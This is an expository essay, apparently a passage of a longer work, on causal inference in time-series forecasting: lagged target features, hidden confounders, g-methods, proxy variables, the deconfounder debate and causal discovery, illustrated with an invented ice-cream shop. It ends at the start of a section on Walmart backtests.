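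With unrecorded events, leaving out yesterday's sales makes both the forecast and the effect estimate worse. The discount is itself a sign of an event, so its coefficient is too large, and yesterday's sales take over a little of that role. They don't always reduce the bias, however. Suppose U stands for roadworks that keep customers away, and the manager gives discounts to compensate, in addition to other discounts that last equally long:

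X(t) = U(t) + W(t)
Y(t) = X(t) − U(t) + v(t)

where U and W are persistent and independent. The regression without yesterday's sales gives an effect of 0.50, and including them lowers it to 0.40, further from the true value of 1. Yet the error variance still falls, from 1.50 to 1.40.

Sales have an autocorrelation of 0.53 whether the unrecorded cause is heat or events, but dropping yesterday's sales corrects the effect estimate in one case and increases the bias in the other. The forecaster therefore can't use the autocorrelation to decide whether to drop them, and needs to know how the manager sets discounts.

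In the reacting-price model, sales have no autocorrelation because the manager's price changes exactly cancel the influence of one day's sales on the next. A forecaster who chose lags by autocorrelation would therefore discard yesterday's sales. But yesterday's sales confound the effect of price. Without them, the estimated effect is only two thirds of the true one, and the error variance is a third higher than it would be with them.

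### What residual correction changes

A simple additive version of residual correction is easiest to analyse. The shop regresses sales on X(t), which gives a coefficient b, and calculates yesterday's error r(t−1) = Y(t−1) − bX(t−1). It then forecasts

bX(t) + φr(t−1),

where the best weight φ is the correlation between successive errors.

With unrecorded heat, b is 1 and the error is U(t) + v(t), which has variance 2 and a correlation of 0.4 from day to day. The correction cuts the error variance to 2 × (1 − 0.4²) = 1.68 and leaves the effect of the discount at its true value. Written out in full, the forecast is

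X(t) + 0.4Y(t−1) − 0.4X(t−1).

Residual correction thus brings yesterday's sales back into the forecast, along with yesterday's discount. An ordinary regression on X(t), Y(t−1) and X(t−1) gives the same equation. The harm in this model came from using yesterday's sales without yesterday's discount. Including the discount closes the path that yesterday's sales opened, since the discount lies on that path and is not a collider. It also removes the false second peak, because the forecast then subtracts from yesterday's sales the part that yesterday's discount explains.

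If the shop uses all its past errors instead of only the latest, the best weights are 0.3 for yesterday, 0.15 for the day before, 0.075 for the day before that and so on. The error variance then falls to 1.60. The weights shrink by a constant factor, like those in the averages that Wick and colleagues use.

Correcting the errors helps much less if the missing cause also influences the driver. When events are unrecorded, the regression on the discount attributes part of their influence to the discount. The remaining errors have a correlation of only 0.13, and correcting them lowers the error variance from 1.50 to 1.47. Fitting the discount and yesterday's sales together lowers it to 1.36, because yesterday's sales also give evidence of an event and the model can rely less on the discount as a sign of one. The two-step procedure can't make this adjustment because it fixes the discount's coefficient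 at 1.50 before it uses past sales.

The result is similar for the reacting price. Correction reduces the error variance from 1.33 to 1.19 and leaves the estimated effect at −0.67. A regression that includes yesterday's sales has an error variance of 1.00.

Even if it reopens a backdoor path, a correction with the best weight cannot increase the average squared error in any of these models as long as the shop carries on as before. It can still make the forecast worse on individual days, such as the day after an unrecorded promotion ends. The estimated effect of X(t) is the same with or without the correction.

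Wick and colleagues' main claim is that a model without lagged target features will generalise better to new conditions. To test this, suppose the shop keeps its fitted equations but starts setting X(t) at random each day, with variance 1 and independently of events and past sales. Customers respond as before. The table shows the error variance under the old policy before the arrow and the long-run error variance under the new policy after it.

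| Model | X(t) only | X(t) and Y(t−1) | X(t) with residual correction | X(t), Y(t−1) and X(t−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Unrecorded heat | 2.00 → 2.00 | 1.73 → 1.88 | 1.68 → 1.68 | 1.68 → 1.68 |
| Unrecorded events | 1.50 → 2.25 | 1.36 → 1.95 | 1.47 → 2.08 | 1.36 → 1.95 |
| Reacting price | 1.33 → 1.78 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.19 → 1.31 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

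When heat is unrecorded, the claim is right. The policy shift makes the equation with yesterday's sales less accurate and does not affect the two-step procedure. When the price reacts to past sales, the opposite happens, because the driver's coefficient is the unstable part. Its value of −0.67 depended on the manager's habit of raising the price after busy days, so the two-step forecasts get worse when the habit ends.

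The regression that includes yesterday's sales and yesterday's value of the driver is at least as accurate as the alternatives in every row, before and after the shift. It also estimates the effect correctly in every model except the one with unrecorded events. This supports adding lagged drivers before removing lagged sales. However, the comparison favors the larger regression, because a real shop has to estimate each additional coefficient from limited data and its promotions may affect sales for longer than a day.

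### The dispute over lagged dependent variables

Political scientists have argued about the same choice since at least 2000. They call the target the dependent variable, and they ask, for example, whether a regression of presidential approval on consumer sentiment should include last month's approval. Christopher Achen argued against including such past values in his conference paper *Why Lagged Dependent Variables Can Suppress the Explanatory Power of Other Independent Variables*. The paper was still unpublished when Beck and Katz (2011) counted more than 300 citations of it in *Modeling Dynamics in Time-Series–Cross-Section Political Economy Data*. Cook and Webb (2021), in *Lagged Outcomes, Lagged Predictors, and Lagged Errors*, summarise the concern that if the regression's errors are autocorrelated, the coefficient of the target's past value is generally too large and those of persistent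 predictors are too small. This happens in the example of the shop with unrecorded heat, where the estimated effect is 0.73 instead of 1.00.

In 2006 Keele and Kelly, in *Dynamic Models for Dynamic Theories*, used simulations to measure this bias in a wide variety of circumstances. They found that a lagged outcome is inappropriate in some of them but remains suitable for the dynamic theories that political scientists often test. The shop would need such a theory if eating ice cream were habit-forming, so that

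Y(t) = X(t) + 0.5Y(t−1) + v(t),

with X persistent as before. A regression on X(t) alone then gives a coefficient of 1.67. That is neither the effect of a discount on the same day, which is 1, nor the eventual effect of a permanent discount, which is 2. The error variance is 1.67, and residual correction reduces it to 1.25, while including yesterday's sales reduces it to 1.00 and gives the correct effect.

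Beck and Katz reject the idea that a lagged outcome is harmful in itself. They show that every dynamic model contains one, openly or implicitly, and that the models differ in how quickly they assume influences fade. Most of the alternatives are special cases of

Y(t) = αY(t−1) + β₁X(t) + β₂X(t−1) + v(t).

If β₂ = 0, the general equation becomes the model with a lagged outcome, in which the influence of X and the influence of unmeasured causes fade at the same rate. If β₂ = −αβ₁, it becomes a regression on X(t) alone with autocorrelated errors. The influence of X then ends at once, while the influence of everything unmeasured fades gradually. Beck and Katz consider this an odd assumption to make without a specific reason. Additive residual correction rests on the same assumption, as the coefficients 0.4, 1 and −0.4 for unrecorded heat illustrate. A forecaster can estimate the general equation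 and test which restriction fits the data.

*To Lag or Not to Lag?* (Wilkins, 2017) recommends including more lags when errors are autocorrelated. Wilkins simulated data from the same process that other scholars had used to argue against lagged outcomes. Adding more lags of the outcome and the predictors made the estimates much more accurate, while wrongly leaving out lagged outcomes could cause severe bias.

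Cook and Webb agree that extra lags offer some protection but warn against interpreting them all in the same way. An extra lag may only account for autocorrelated errors, as Wilkins assumes, or it may have an effect of its own, which changes the estimated long-run effect of the predictor. They propose a test to distinguish the two cases and tried it on 1,000 simulated series for each setting. When the predictor's previous value had a tenth of the effect of its current value, the test detected this in 35% of series with 50 observations and in all series with 1,000. A shop with one year of weekly data could easily miss such an effect.

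Retail chains have many shops, often with short sales histories. If a model estimates a separate average level for each shop and also includes past sales, its estimates are biased. Economists call this Nickell bias, and it shrinks as the histories grow longer. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) compares it with the bias from omitting past outcomes that belong in the model. Omitting them often biased estimates of treatment effects much more, and in the simulations this bias was the larger one at every strength of correlation between past and current outcomes. Dropping past outcomes to avoid Nickell bias may therefore make the estimates more biased.

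### Past sales as confounder and intermediate step

A manager who plans prices for several days needs to know how both yesterday's price and today's price affect today's sales. In the model with a reacting price, yesterday's sales are a confounder for the effect of today's price and an intermediate step for the effect of yesterday's price. If yesterday's price had been one unit higher and today's price were the same, today's sales would change by −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.

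A regression of today's sales on both days' prices and yesterday's sales gives yesterday's price a coefficient of zero, because yesterday's price affects today's sales only through yesterday's sales, which the regression holds fixed. If the analyst leaves out yesterday's sales, the coefficients are −0.75 for today's price and −0.25 for yesterday's, when the true effects are −1 and −0.5. In this simple model, the analyst can get the correct effect of yesterday's price by keeping yesterday's sales in the regression and multiplying their effect on today's sales (0.5) by the effect of price on same-day sales (−1), which gives −0.5.

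Multiplying along the path can fail if the manager also reacts to something else that past prices influence. Suppose customers can order ice cream in advance, and the manager looks at the day's orders before setting the price. A discount yesterday reduces today's orders, because some customers still have full freezers. Unrecorded local events raise both orders and sales. To estimate the effect of today's price, the analyst has to hold today's orders fixed. The same regression cannot also estimate the full effect of yesterday's price, because holding orders fixed removes the part that runs through orders and creates a false association between yesterday's price and the events, since both affect orders.

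The biostatistician James Robins encountered this problem in studies of mortality among workers. Exposure to a hazard can make workers ill, and those who fall ill may leave the job, so their health is both an effect of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure. Beginning in 1986, Robins developed several solutions, now known as g-methods. *How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* (Blackwell and Glynn, 2018) explains two of them for political scientists.

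Sequential g-estimation uses a separate regression for each day's price. With the reacting price, it works as follows.

1. Regress today's sales on today's price and the variables that confound its effect, here yesterday's sales. The coefficient of price is −1.
2. Subtract this effect from today's sales. The result is Y(t) + X(t), or what the shop would have sold at its average price.
3. Regress the adjusted sales on yesterday's price and the confounders of that price, here the sales of the day before yesterday. The coefficient of yesterday's price is −0.5, the correct effect.

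If there are advance orders, today's orders go only into the regression in step 1, and yesterday's go into the one in step 3. Each regression controls only for variables that came before the price whose effect it estimates, so it neither blocks part of that effect nor opens a path through a later common effect.

Blackwell and Glynn compared sequential g-estimation with a conventional regression in simulations where past treatments had no effect on the current outcome. When treatments influenced a later confounder, as discounts influence later orders here, the conventional regression produced a false effect. Its error did not disappear with more data and was larger than the error of a regression without controls. When treatments did not influence the confounder, the conventional regression was slightly more accurate than sequential g-estimation. In real data on welfare spending and transnational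 terrorism, both methods linked higher spending to fewer later incidents, but sequential g-estimation gave an estimated effect after one year that was about 60% larger. Blackwell and Glynn attribute the difference to controls that past spending had influenced, such as the share of government held by left-wing parties. The true effect is unknown, so we can't tell from this example which estimate is more accurate.

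Robins's other solution is to reweight the data so that past sales no longer predict the price. Suppose half of all days follow a slow day, and the manager charges 5 with probability 0.8 after slow days and 0.2 after busy ones, or 0.5 overall. A day with a price of 5 gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it follows a slow day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it follows a busy one. In the weighted data, a price of 5 is equally common after slow and busy days, so the analyst can regress sales on prices without including past sales. To estimate the effect of a sequence of prices, the analyst multiplies the daily weights. Ten consecutive days with a weight of 2.5 have a combined weight of more than 9,500, so a few unusual sequences can dominate the estimate.

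Weighting requires a correct model of how the shop sets prices, whereas sequential g-estimation requires a correct model of sales. Blackwell and Glynn recommend choosing the method that models the process the analyst understands better. A retailer with written pricing rules may find weighting easier, provided it sometimes charges each of the two prices after slow days and after busy ones.

Both methods assume sequential ignorability, meaning that each day's price is independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded past. *Causal Inference with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* (2022) distinguishes methods that make this assumption from those that assume strict exogeneity, under which past sales do not influence later prices. A model with a fixed average level for each shop typically needs strict exogeneity. It can remove the influence of unrecorded, permanent differences between shops,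 such as location, but it does not allow for a manager who cuts prices after slow days.

Sequential ignorability allows for that manager but not for one with a private list of local events. In the model with unrecorded events, the first regression of sequential g-estimation would estimate the discount's effect as 1.36, the same wrong answer as an ordinary regression that includes yesterday's sales.

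## Theory: what can be learned when a confounder is unobserved

Sequential g-estimation fails in the model with unrecorded events because the events are missing from the data, and recording the same variables for more days would not help. This can be proved with an example of two invented shops, where each day is independent of the next and all variables are normally distributed deviations from their averages.

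At the market-square shop, local events (U) bring in customers and also prompt the manager to give larger discounts:

X = U + e
Y = X + U + v

U, e and v are independent with variance 1. One more unit of discount raises sales by 1. The station shop has no such events. Its discounts have variance 2, and its sales are

Y = 1.5X + w,

where w is independent of X and has variance 1.5. Here one more unit of discount raises sales by 1.5.

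An analyst who has data only on discounts and sales cannot tell these shops apart. At both, discounts have variance 2, sales have variance 6, and the covariance is 3. For normal variables with an average of zero, these three numbers determine the joint distribution. The best forecast is 1.5X at both shops, with an error variance of 1.5, so a backtest would give both the same score. The scores would differ only if the shops began to set discounts at random. If the variance of discounts stayed at 2, the error variance of the 1.5X forecast would rise to 2.5 at the market-square shop and stay at 1.5 at the station.

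The records even fit a shop where discounts have no effect on sales. If U has variance 1.8, e has variance 0.2 and sales equal (5/3)U + v, the three numbers are again 2, 6 and 3. To estimate the effect from such records, the analyst has to assume something about the confounder or find further data that reflect it.

### Confounders that stay constant or change slowly

A confounder that never changes is the easiest to remove. In a chain of shops, those near the beach may sell more and also give larger discounts. Subtracting yesterday's values from today's gives

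Y(t) − Y(t−1) = b[X(t) − X(t−1)] + d[U(t) − U(t−1)] + noise,

and the term with U disappears if U is the location. This is differencing. A fixed-effects regression subtracts each shop's own average instead. Both assume that the confounder's influence on sales is as constant as the confounder itself.

Differencing only partly removes the influence of events that last several days. In the earlier model with unrecorded events, U had a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, and a plain regression gave an effect of 1.50 instead of 1. A regression of daily changes gives 1.17. If each event lasted a single day, differencing would leave the estimate at 1.50. Differencing can also bias the estimate when no confounder is missing. In the model with a reacting price, it gives −0.75 instead of −1, because the outcome becomes today's sales minus yesterday's, and yesterday's sales influenced today's price.

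If a confounder changes slowly, an analyst can compare each day with a smooth trend through the surrounding days, as air pollution researchers do to remove seasonal causes of death. Even a crude trend, the average of the day before and the day after, brings the estimate down to 1.13. The analyst has to assume that the confounder changes slowly enough for the trend to follow, and that the driver also has faster variation unrelated to the confounder. A more flexible trend removes more of the confounder, but also more of the variation in discounts needed to estimate their effect.

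### Proxies for the missing confounder

Earlier, a nearby kiosk's drink sales stood in for unrecorded events, and adding them to the regression removed only part of the bias. *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) shows that a second proxy of a different type can remove the rest. One proxy, W, must be an outcome that reflects the confounder but is not influenced by the driver, such as the kiosk's drink sales. The other, Z, must be associated with the confounder or the driver without influencing either outcome. At the market-square shop, Z could be the number of permits the town issues to street performers, if performers come for the crowds and do not attract customers. Let W and Z each equal U plus independent noise of variance 1. The calculation then has four steps.

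1. Regress ice cream sales on discounts and permits. The coefficients are 1.33 and 0.33.
2. Regress drink sales on discounts and permits. Both coefficients are 0.33.
3. Divide the two coefficients of permits. Permits predict both kinds of sales only because they are a sign of events, so the ratio, 0.33/0.33 = 1, measures how strongly events affect ice cream sales relative to drink sales.
4. Subtract the discount's false effect on drinks, multiplied by this ratio, from its apparent effect on ice cream. The result is 1.33 − 1 × 0.33 = 1, the true effect.

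With drink sales as the only proxy, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the data do not determine even the sign of the effect in a linear model of this kind. Their general method replaces the ratio with a bridge function b(W, x), which must satisfy

E[Y | U, X = x] = E[b(W, x) | U, X = x].

The average of b(W, x) over all days is then E[Y | do(X = x)]. The analyst can't check this equation directly because U was not recorded, but can solve E[Y | Z, X] = E[b(W, X) | Z, X], which contains only recorded variables. The solution is unique if W varies enough with Z on days with the same discount.

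A control outcome can also be used simply to detect confounding. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen cite research on drinking water in rural southern India, where children had slightly more diarrhoea when the water contained more *E. coli*. They also had more coughs and congestion, by a similar amount. The bacteria are unlikely to cause those symptoms, so confounding probably explains at least part of the association with diarrhoea.

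Choosing the proxies is the hard part. According to *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020), the analyst must correctly sort covariates into common causes of treatment and outcome, proxies on the treatment side, and proxies on the outcome side. For example, if the shop's discount draws customers away from the kiosk, drink sales are not a valid control outcome.

In a time series, past and future values can serve as proxies because the future cannot influence the past. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe research that uses the next day's air pollution as a control exposure for today's deaths, and *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021) discusses methods that use past treatments and outcomes as proxies. In the model with lasting events, an analyst can use the previous day's sales as W and the next day's discount as Z. The next day's discount is available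 in old records, though a forecaster doesn't need it. The table compares this method with the others when the true effect is 1. In the right-hand column, discounts unrelated to events also persist, with a correlation of 0.5 from day to day.

| Method | Other discounts independent from day to day | Other discounts also persist |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on today's discount | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| The same with yesterday's sales | 1.36 | 1.35 |
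| Daily changes | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Deviations from the neighbouring days | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Yesterday's sales and tomorrow's discount as proxies | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The estimate from the proxies is exactly right in one column and badly wrong in the other. If the other discounts persist, yesterday's sales are associated with today's discount for a reason unrelated to events, so yesterday's sales are no longer a valid control outcome. Tomorrow's discount would also be an invalid proxy if the shop announced it in advance and customers waited for it.

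*Causal Modeling with Stochastic Confounders* (Vo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses proxies to infer a hidden confounder that changes gradually, such as the fertility of a field. It assumes that, given the confounder, one season's fertiliser and harvest are independent of the next season's. A similar assumption would fail for daily ice cream sales, because customers who still have ice cream in their freezers from one day may buy less the next.

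### Instruments and intermediate steps

An instrument, such as the supplier's cost, must have no connection with the target except through the driver. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen warn that the method is highly sensitive to violations of its conditions, and in a time series these are easy to violate by accident. Suppose the supplier pays the shop a rebate, Z(t), which has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 from day to day. The shop passes it on, and customers who stocked up yesterday buy less today:

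X(t) = Z(t) + U(t) + e(t)
Y(t) = X(t) − 0.5X(t−1) + U(t) + v(t)

The effect of today's discount on today's sales is 1, but dividing the rebate's covariance with sales by its covariance with the discount gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The estimate is wrong because today's rebate is correlated with yesterday's rebate, and therefore with yesterday's discount. Holding yesterday's rebate fixed removes this correlation and gives the correct answer.

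If local events also influence the rebate, it is no longer a valid instrument, but it can still serve as the control exposure in the proxy method. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that their estimate of the effect is correct with unlimited data if either the bridge function is right or the instrument is valid. Researchers who test such methods usually simulate the instruments. *Sequential Treatment Effect Estimation with Unmeasured Confounders* (2025), for example, simulates three instruments, seven recorded confounders and three unobserved ones at each time step. A shop, by contrast, would have to use what it knows about its supplier to argue that the rebate is unrelated to local events.

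Front-door adjustment, used earlier to find the effect of advertising through website visits, requires data on the step through which the driver affects sales. At the market-square shop, this could be the number of coupons that customers redeem. However, an event that fills the street would probably also directly increase the number of coupons redeemed, and the method would then fail.

*Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo, 2026) extends front-door adjustment to patients whose treatment changes over time. The intermediate step is the patient's hidden state, which treatments alter and measurements reflect. The history of treatments and measurements must be sufficient to reconstruct this state. The simplest version also requires that any hidden disturbance affecting a treatment decision and a measurement at the same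 moment does not persist. In simulated cancer data, a neural network that guarantees the reconstruction estimated average treatment effects on tumour volume with a mean absolute error of 0.17, compared with 0.53 for an otherwise identical network without the guarantee. For body weight, the errors were 0.09 and 2.03. The simulation shows that a model's structure can greatly affect its accuracy when its assumptions hold, but hospital records can't confirm that they do.

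### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis does not require the analyst to remove the confounder. The analyst assumes a limit on its strength and calculates which effects remain possible. For the two shops at the start, let r be the share of the variance in discounts that comes from unrecorded events, and s the share of the forecast's error variance that a record of events would explain. The difference between the regression coefficient of 1.5 and the true effect then has the size

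√[0.75 × s × r/(1 − r)],

where 0.75 is the forecast's error variance divided by the variance of discounts. At the market-square shop, r is 1/2 and s is 1/3, so the difference is 0.5.

An analyst who doesn't know r and s may still be able to put upper bounds on them. If the manager gives discounts mainly for reasons other than events, so that r is at most 0.2, and s is at most 0.5, the effect lies between 1.19 and 1.81. For the effect to be zero, events would have to account for at least three quarters of the variance in discounts, even if they explained all of the forecast error. Someone who knows the shop can judge whether that is plausible. A range like this is often enough to decide whether a discount pays for itself.

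### Learning a substitute from many series

Limits and proxies depend on someone's knowledge of the shop. Some newer methods are instead meant to infer the confounder from patterns in the data. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) defend one such method, the deconfounder. If the manager gives discounts, puts out a stand and buys radio advertising whenever there is an event, these three drivers rise and fall together. To explain this pattern, the analyst fits a factor model with a few hidden variables, chosen so that the drivers are independent of one another once those variables are held fixed. The analyst then uses the inferred variables as a substitute for the confounder in the model of sales.

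Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Time Series Deconfounder*, adapt the method to treatments that change over time. At each step, a recurrent neural network calculates a substitute z(t) from the patient's earlier treatments and measurements. Separate output networks then predict each current treatment from z(t) and the current measurements x(t), so that the model has the form

p(a₁, …, a_k | z, x) = p(a₁ | z, x) × … × p(a_k | z, x).

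To check the fit, Bica and colleagues compare the treatments the model generates with those given to patients outside its training data. If the model passes, a second model uses the substitute to estimate treatment effects. The method assumes that every unobserved confounder affects at least two treatments. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) points out that it also fails if there is only one treatment at each step. A shop that varies only its price therefore cannot use it.

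In simulations with 5,000 patients and three treatments, the estimates were close to those of a model given the true confounder. When Bica and colleagues removed from the data a confounder that affected only one treatment, the estimates were about as poor as with no correction. They also tested the method on records of 6,256 intensive care patients who received antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure or mechanical ventilation. With a neural network as the second model, the substitute reduced the error for oxygen saturation from 1.74 to between 1.17 and 1.28, depending on its number of dimensions. Such records contain only the outcomes of treatments that patients received, and Bica and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of hidden confounding in real data cannot be known.

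*Deconfounded Time Series Forecasting* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) applies this idea to forecasting. A recurrent network again calculates the substitute from past inputs, and any existing forecasting network can use it as an additional input. Training minimises the forecast error plus a weighted error in predicting the drivers, with a penalty against overfitting. Gao and colleagues used daily weather data from South Australia, training on 1980 to 2010 and testing on 2016 to 2020. The table shows the mean squared error without the substitute before the arrow and with it after.

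| Forecasting network | 12 days ahead | 48 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.309 → 0.210 | 0.368 → 0.210 |
| TimeMixer | 0.391 → 0.220 | 0.538 → 0.222 |
| TimesNet | 0.330 → 0.208 | 0.391 → 0.208 |
| PatchTST | 0.350 → 0.218 | 0.414 → 0.215 |
| Nonstationary Transformer | 0.238 → 0.210 | 0.230 → 0.210 |

Across the four forecast horizons tested, the reduction ranged from 0.9% to 58.7%. In artificial data with a known confounder, the substitute's correlation with that confounder was above 0.85. After a shift in the data, the error rose by less than 15%, compared with 40 to 60% for conventional models. *Deconfounding Multi-Cause Latent Confounders*, a related paper by Gao, Li and colleagues, uses a substitute to correct climate models' rainfall predictions.

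### The dispute over the deconfounder

A factor model can find the hidden cause of the drivers without showing whether it is a confounder. Suppose the market-square shop has three drivers, each equal to U plus its own noise, and sales equal the sum of the drivers plus U plus noise v, where U and all the noise terms have variance 1. Each driver has an effect of 1, but a regression of sales on all three gives each a coefficient of 1.25. At another shop, U is the manager's marketing calendar, which coordinates the drivers but has no direct effect on sales. Each driver there has an effect of 1.25, and the noise in sales has variance 1.25. The records of the two shops again have the same joint distribution, so the factor model returns the same substitute for U at both, although U is a confounder only at the market-square shop.

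D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proves that this problem is general. If there is any confounding, the effects are not identified without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, even if the analyst knows the joint distribution of the confounder and the drivers. If the drivers leave some doubt about the confounder, many relations between confounder and outcome fit the data, as with the marketing calendar. If the drivers reveal the confounder with certainty, there are no comparable days. For example, when the pattern of discounts, stands and advertising always shows whether there is an event, the shop never has the same pattern on days with and without one. In one of D'Amour's linear examples, effects with the wrong sign and effects almost twice as large as the true ones fit the data equally well.

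Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, criticise a different step. Making the drivers independent of one another does not make them independent of the sales the shop would have had anyway. To adapt their example, suppose that on naturally busy days the manager either gives a discount or puts out a stand, but not both, and that on quiet days the manager does both or neither. If the four combinations are equally common, discounts and stands are independent, so there is no correlation between them for a factor model to explain. Neither alone is associated with how busy the day is, but the combination identifies the busy days exactly. Even if neither has any effect on sales, each will appear to work well alone, and the two will appear to cancel when combined.

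*Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) replies that these counterexamples violate the method's assumptions. The assumptions require a hidden variable that makes the drivers independent of one another and, with the recorded covariates, removes all confounding of the drivers taken together. A single function of the drivers must also determine that variable exactly, a condition that can hold approximately when there are many drivers and few hidden causes. Wang and Blei argue that such confounders are "effectively observed". They also say that the method is not a turnkey solution and that researchers should still try to measure confounders.

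Ogburn and colleagues accept that these assumptions are sufficient to recover the confounder, but they find this unsurprising and say that it creates a new problem. If the confounder is a function of the drivers, it cannot change while the drivers stay fixed, so expressions in the original theorems such as "expected sales with these drivers and a different value of the confounder" have no meaning. They accept that one of those theorems is largely correct, because it assumes that the confounder is group membership and that effects are the same in all groups, which is close to the assumption behind fixed effects.

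Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, ask what the substitute adds even if the assumptions hold. In the shop's linear example with m drivers, an ordinary regression overstates each effect by 1/(m + 1). The error is 0.5 with one driver, 0.25 with three and 0.1 with nine, and it vanishes as the number grows. Grimmer and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on all the drivers becomes unbiased under the deconfounder's own conditions, so the factor model is unnecessary. (The errors still add up. With nine drivers, the estimated effect of raising all of them by one unit is 0.9 too high.)

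They also repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, and neither method was reliably better. In Wang and Blei's main application, the effect of actors on film revenue, both methods estimated that the comic writer Stan Lee's brief cameos increased revenue more than eightfold, for an implied total of $15.5 billion. Simply adjusting for each film's budget, the kind of shared confounder that the substitute should have captured, gave far more reasonable results.

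Wang and Blei, who defend the deconfounder, do not recommend it for causes that influence one another, "such as a time series". Bica and colleagues partly avoid this problem by conditioning on the past, so that only treatments given at the same time must be independent. But the variables that serve as treatments in Gao and colleagues' weather data include pressure, humidity and wind, which physically influence one another.

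### Do better forecasts show that the substitute is the confounder?

Bica and colleagues answer D'Amour by citing their experimental results and the variance of their estimates, which they expect to be high if the data do not determine the effects. One of D'Amour's experiments suggests that this test is unreliable. With 15,000 observations, a weak penalty in the fitting procedure could move the estimate anywhere within the range of possible effects, so estimates can agree closely because they share a penalty.

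A gain in forecast accuracy is no better as a test, because it would be the same at the shop with the marketing calendar and the shop with events. Gao and colleagues' substitute also contains no new information. It is a function g of past inputs, and

E[Y | past inputs, g(past inputs)] = E[Y | past inputs].

A forecasting network that learned perfectly from the same past data would gain nothing from the substitute. The improvement must therefore come from easier or better training, or from parts of the past that the original network did not use. Such an improvement is a good reason to use the substitute in a forecast, but it isn't evidence about the effects of interventions.

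Gao and colleagues define confounding bias as a difference between E[Y | A, X] and E[Y | A, X, Z], where A is the treatments, X the other measurements and Z the hidden variable. By this definition, any hidden variable that improves the forecast creates confounding bias. Unrecorded heat would create it even if the shop's manager ignored the weather when setting discounts, although a regression on discounts alone would then give their true effect.

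Another possible explanation for the weather results is that the substitute helped the networks to fall back on seasonal averages. With the substitute, the errors of all five networks are between 0.208 and 0.222, whether they forecast 12 or 48 days ahead. The error of a forecast that just gives the normal value for the season would also hardly depend on the horizon, but Gao and colleagues do not compare the networks with such a forecast. They find a correlation of 0.73 between the substitute and an index of the El Niño cycle, which they take as confirmation that the substitute captures real atmospheric causes. The correlation makes it plausible that the substitute reflects the state of the climate, but it doesn't show that adjusting for the substitute gives the effect of changing the humidity, which nobody did in these data.

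Recent work on related methods is more cautious. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) infers a confounder from the treatments of neighbouring places, assuming that the confounder varies smoothly across the map. The paper says this makes recovery of the confounder more plausible, "though not guaranteed". *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) does not need several treatments. It uses the series of outcomes to infer confounders that do not change over time, assuming that each outcome depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) notes that deconfounder methods generally lack identification guarantees unless they make assumptions about functional form, and uses proxies instead.

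### Discovering a graph when variables are missing

All these methods need at least part of the causal graph. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer it by testing which variables are independent when others are held fixed. Some of them, such as Fast Causal Inference (FCI) and LPCMCI, a related algorithm for time series, allow for unobserved variables. These return one graph that represents all the causal graphs that fit the test results equally well, and the marks at the ends of its edges show what those causal graphs have in common.

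| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, and they share an unobserved cause |
| A o→ B | B does not influence A, but A may influence B, share an unobserved cause with it, or both |

For the market-square and station shops, the algorithm can return only X o→ Y, and even that result requires specifying that the manager sets the discount before the day's sales.

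Additional variables can settle the question. Suppose the harbour café's flyers raise its coffee sales but have no association with tubs sold the next day, and heat raises ice cream sales but has no association with coffee sales. If coffee and ice cream sales are still associated, FCI returns a double-headed arrow between them, correctly indicating a missing cause such as the cruise ship. The supplier's cost can also help rule out a hidden cause. In the earlier example with price, cost and unrecorded events, a regression of sales on price and cost gives cost a coefficient of −d/2, where d is the influence of events on sales. If the analyst knows that price does not influence cost, and finds that cost and sales are independent on days with the same price, the algorithm can establish that price influences sales without a hidden common cause.

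This conclusion assumes that influences do not cancel exactly. They did cancel in the model with a reacting price, where sales had no autocorrelation. The conclusion also requires enough data, since a weak association can easily go undetected in a short series. Where the graph does not rule out a hidden common cause, it does not give the size of the effect, so the analyst still needs a proxy, an instrument or a limit on the strength of confounding.

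A method for "confounded" time series may still require the confounders to be recorded. In *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*, Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026) use machine learning to remove the influence of recorded confounders and then test which lags matter. In their simulations, about 5% of the arrows the method found were false, compared with 13% for a standard vector autoregression, and it also forecast better. But an arrow in their graph means Granger causality, and the method can't adjust for confounders missing from the data. Tan and colleagues note that another recent method, CD-NOTS, does allow hidden confounders if each is a smooth function of time. Analysts make the same assumption when they subtract a smooth trend, and it would not cover an event that lasts for a day.

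## Backtests: do causally chosen features forecast better?

A backtest can show whether features chosen using a causal graph give more accurate forecasts, but not whether the graph is right. The most direct evidence on lagged target features comes from Wick and colleagues, who recommend leaving these features out of the main model.

### Walmart sales with and without lagged features

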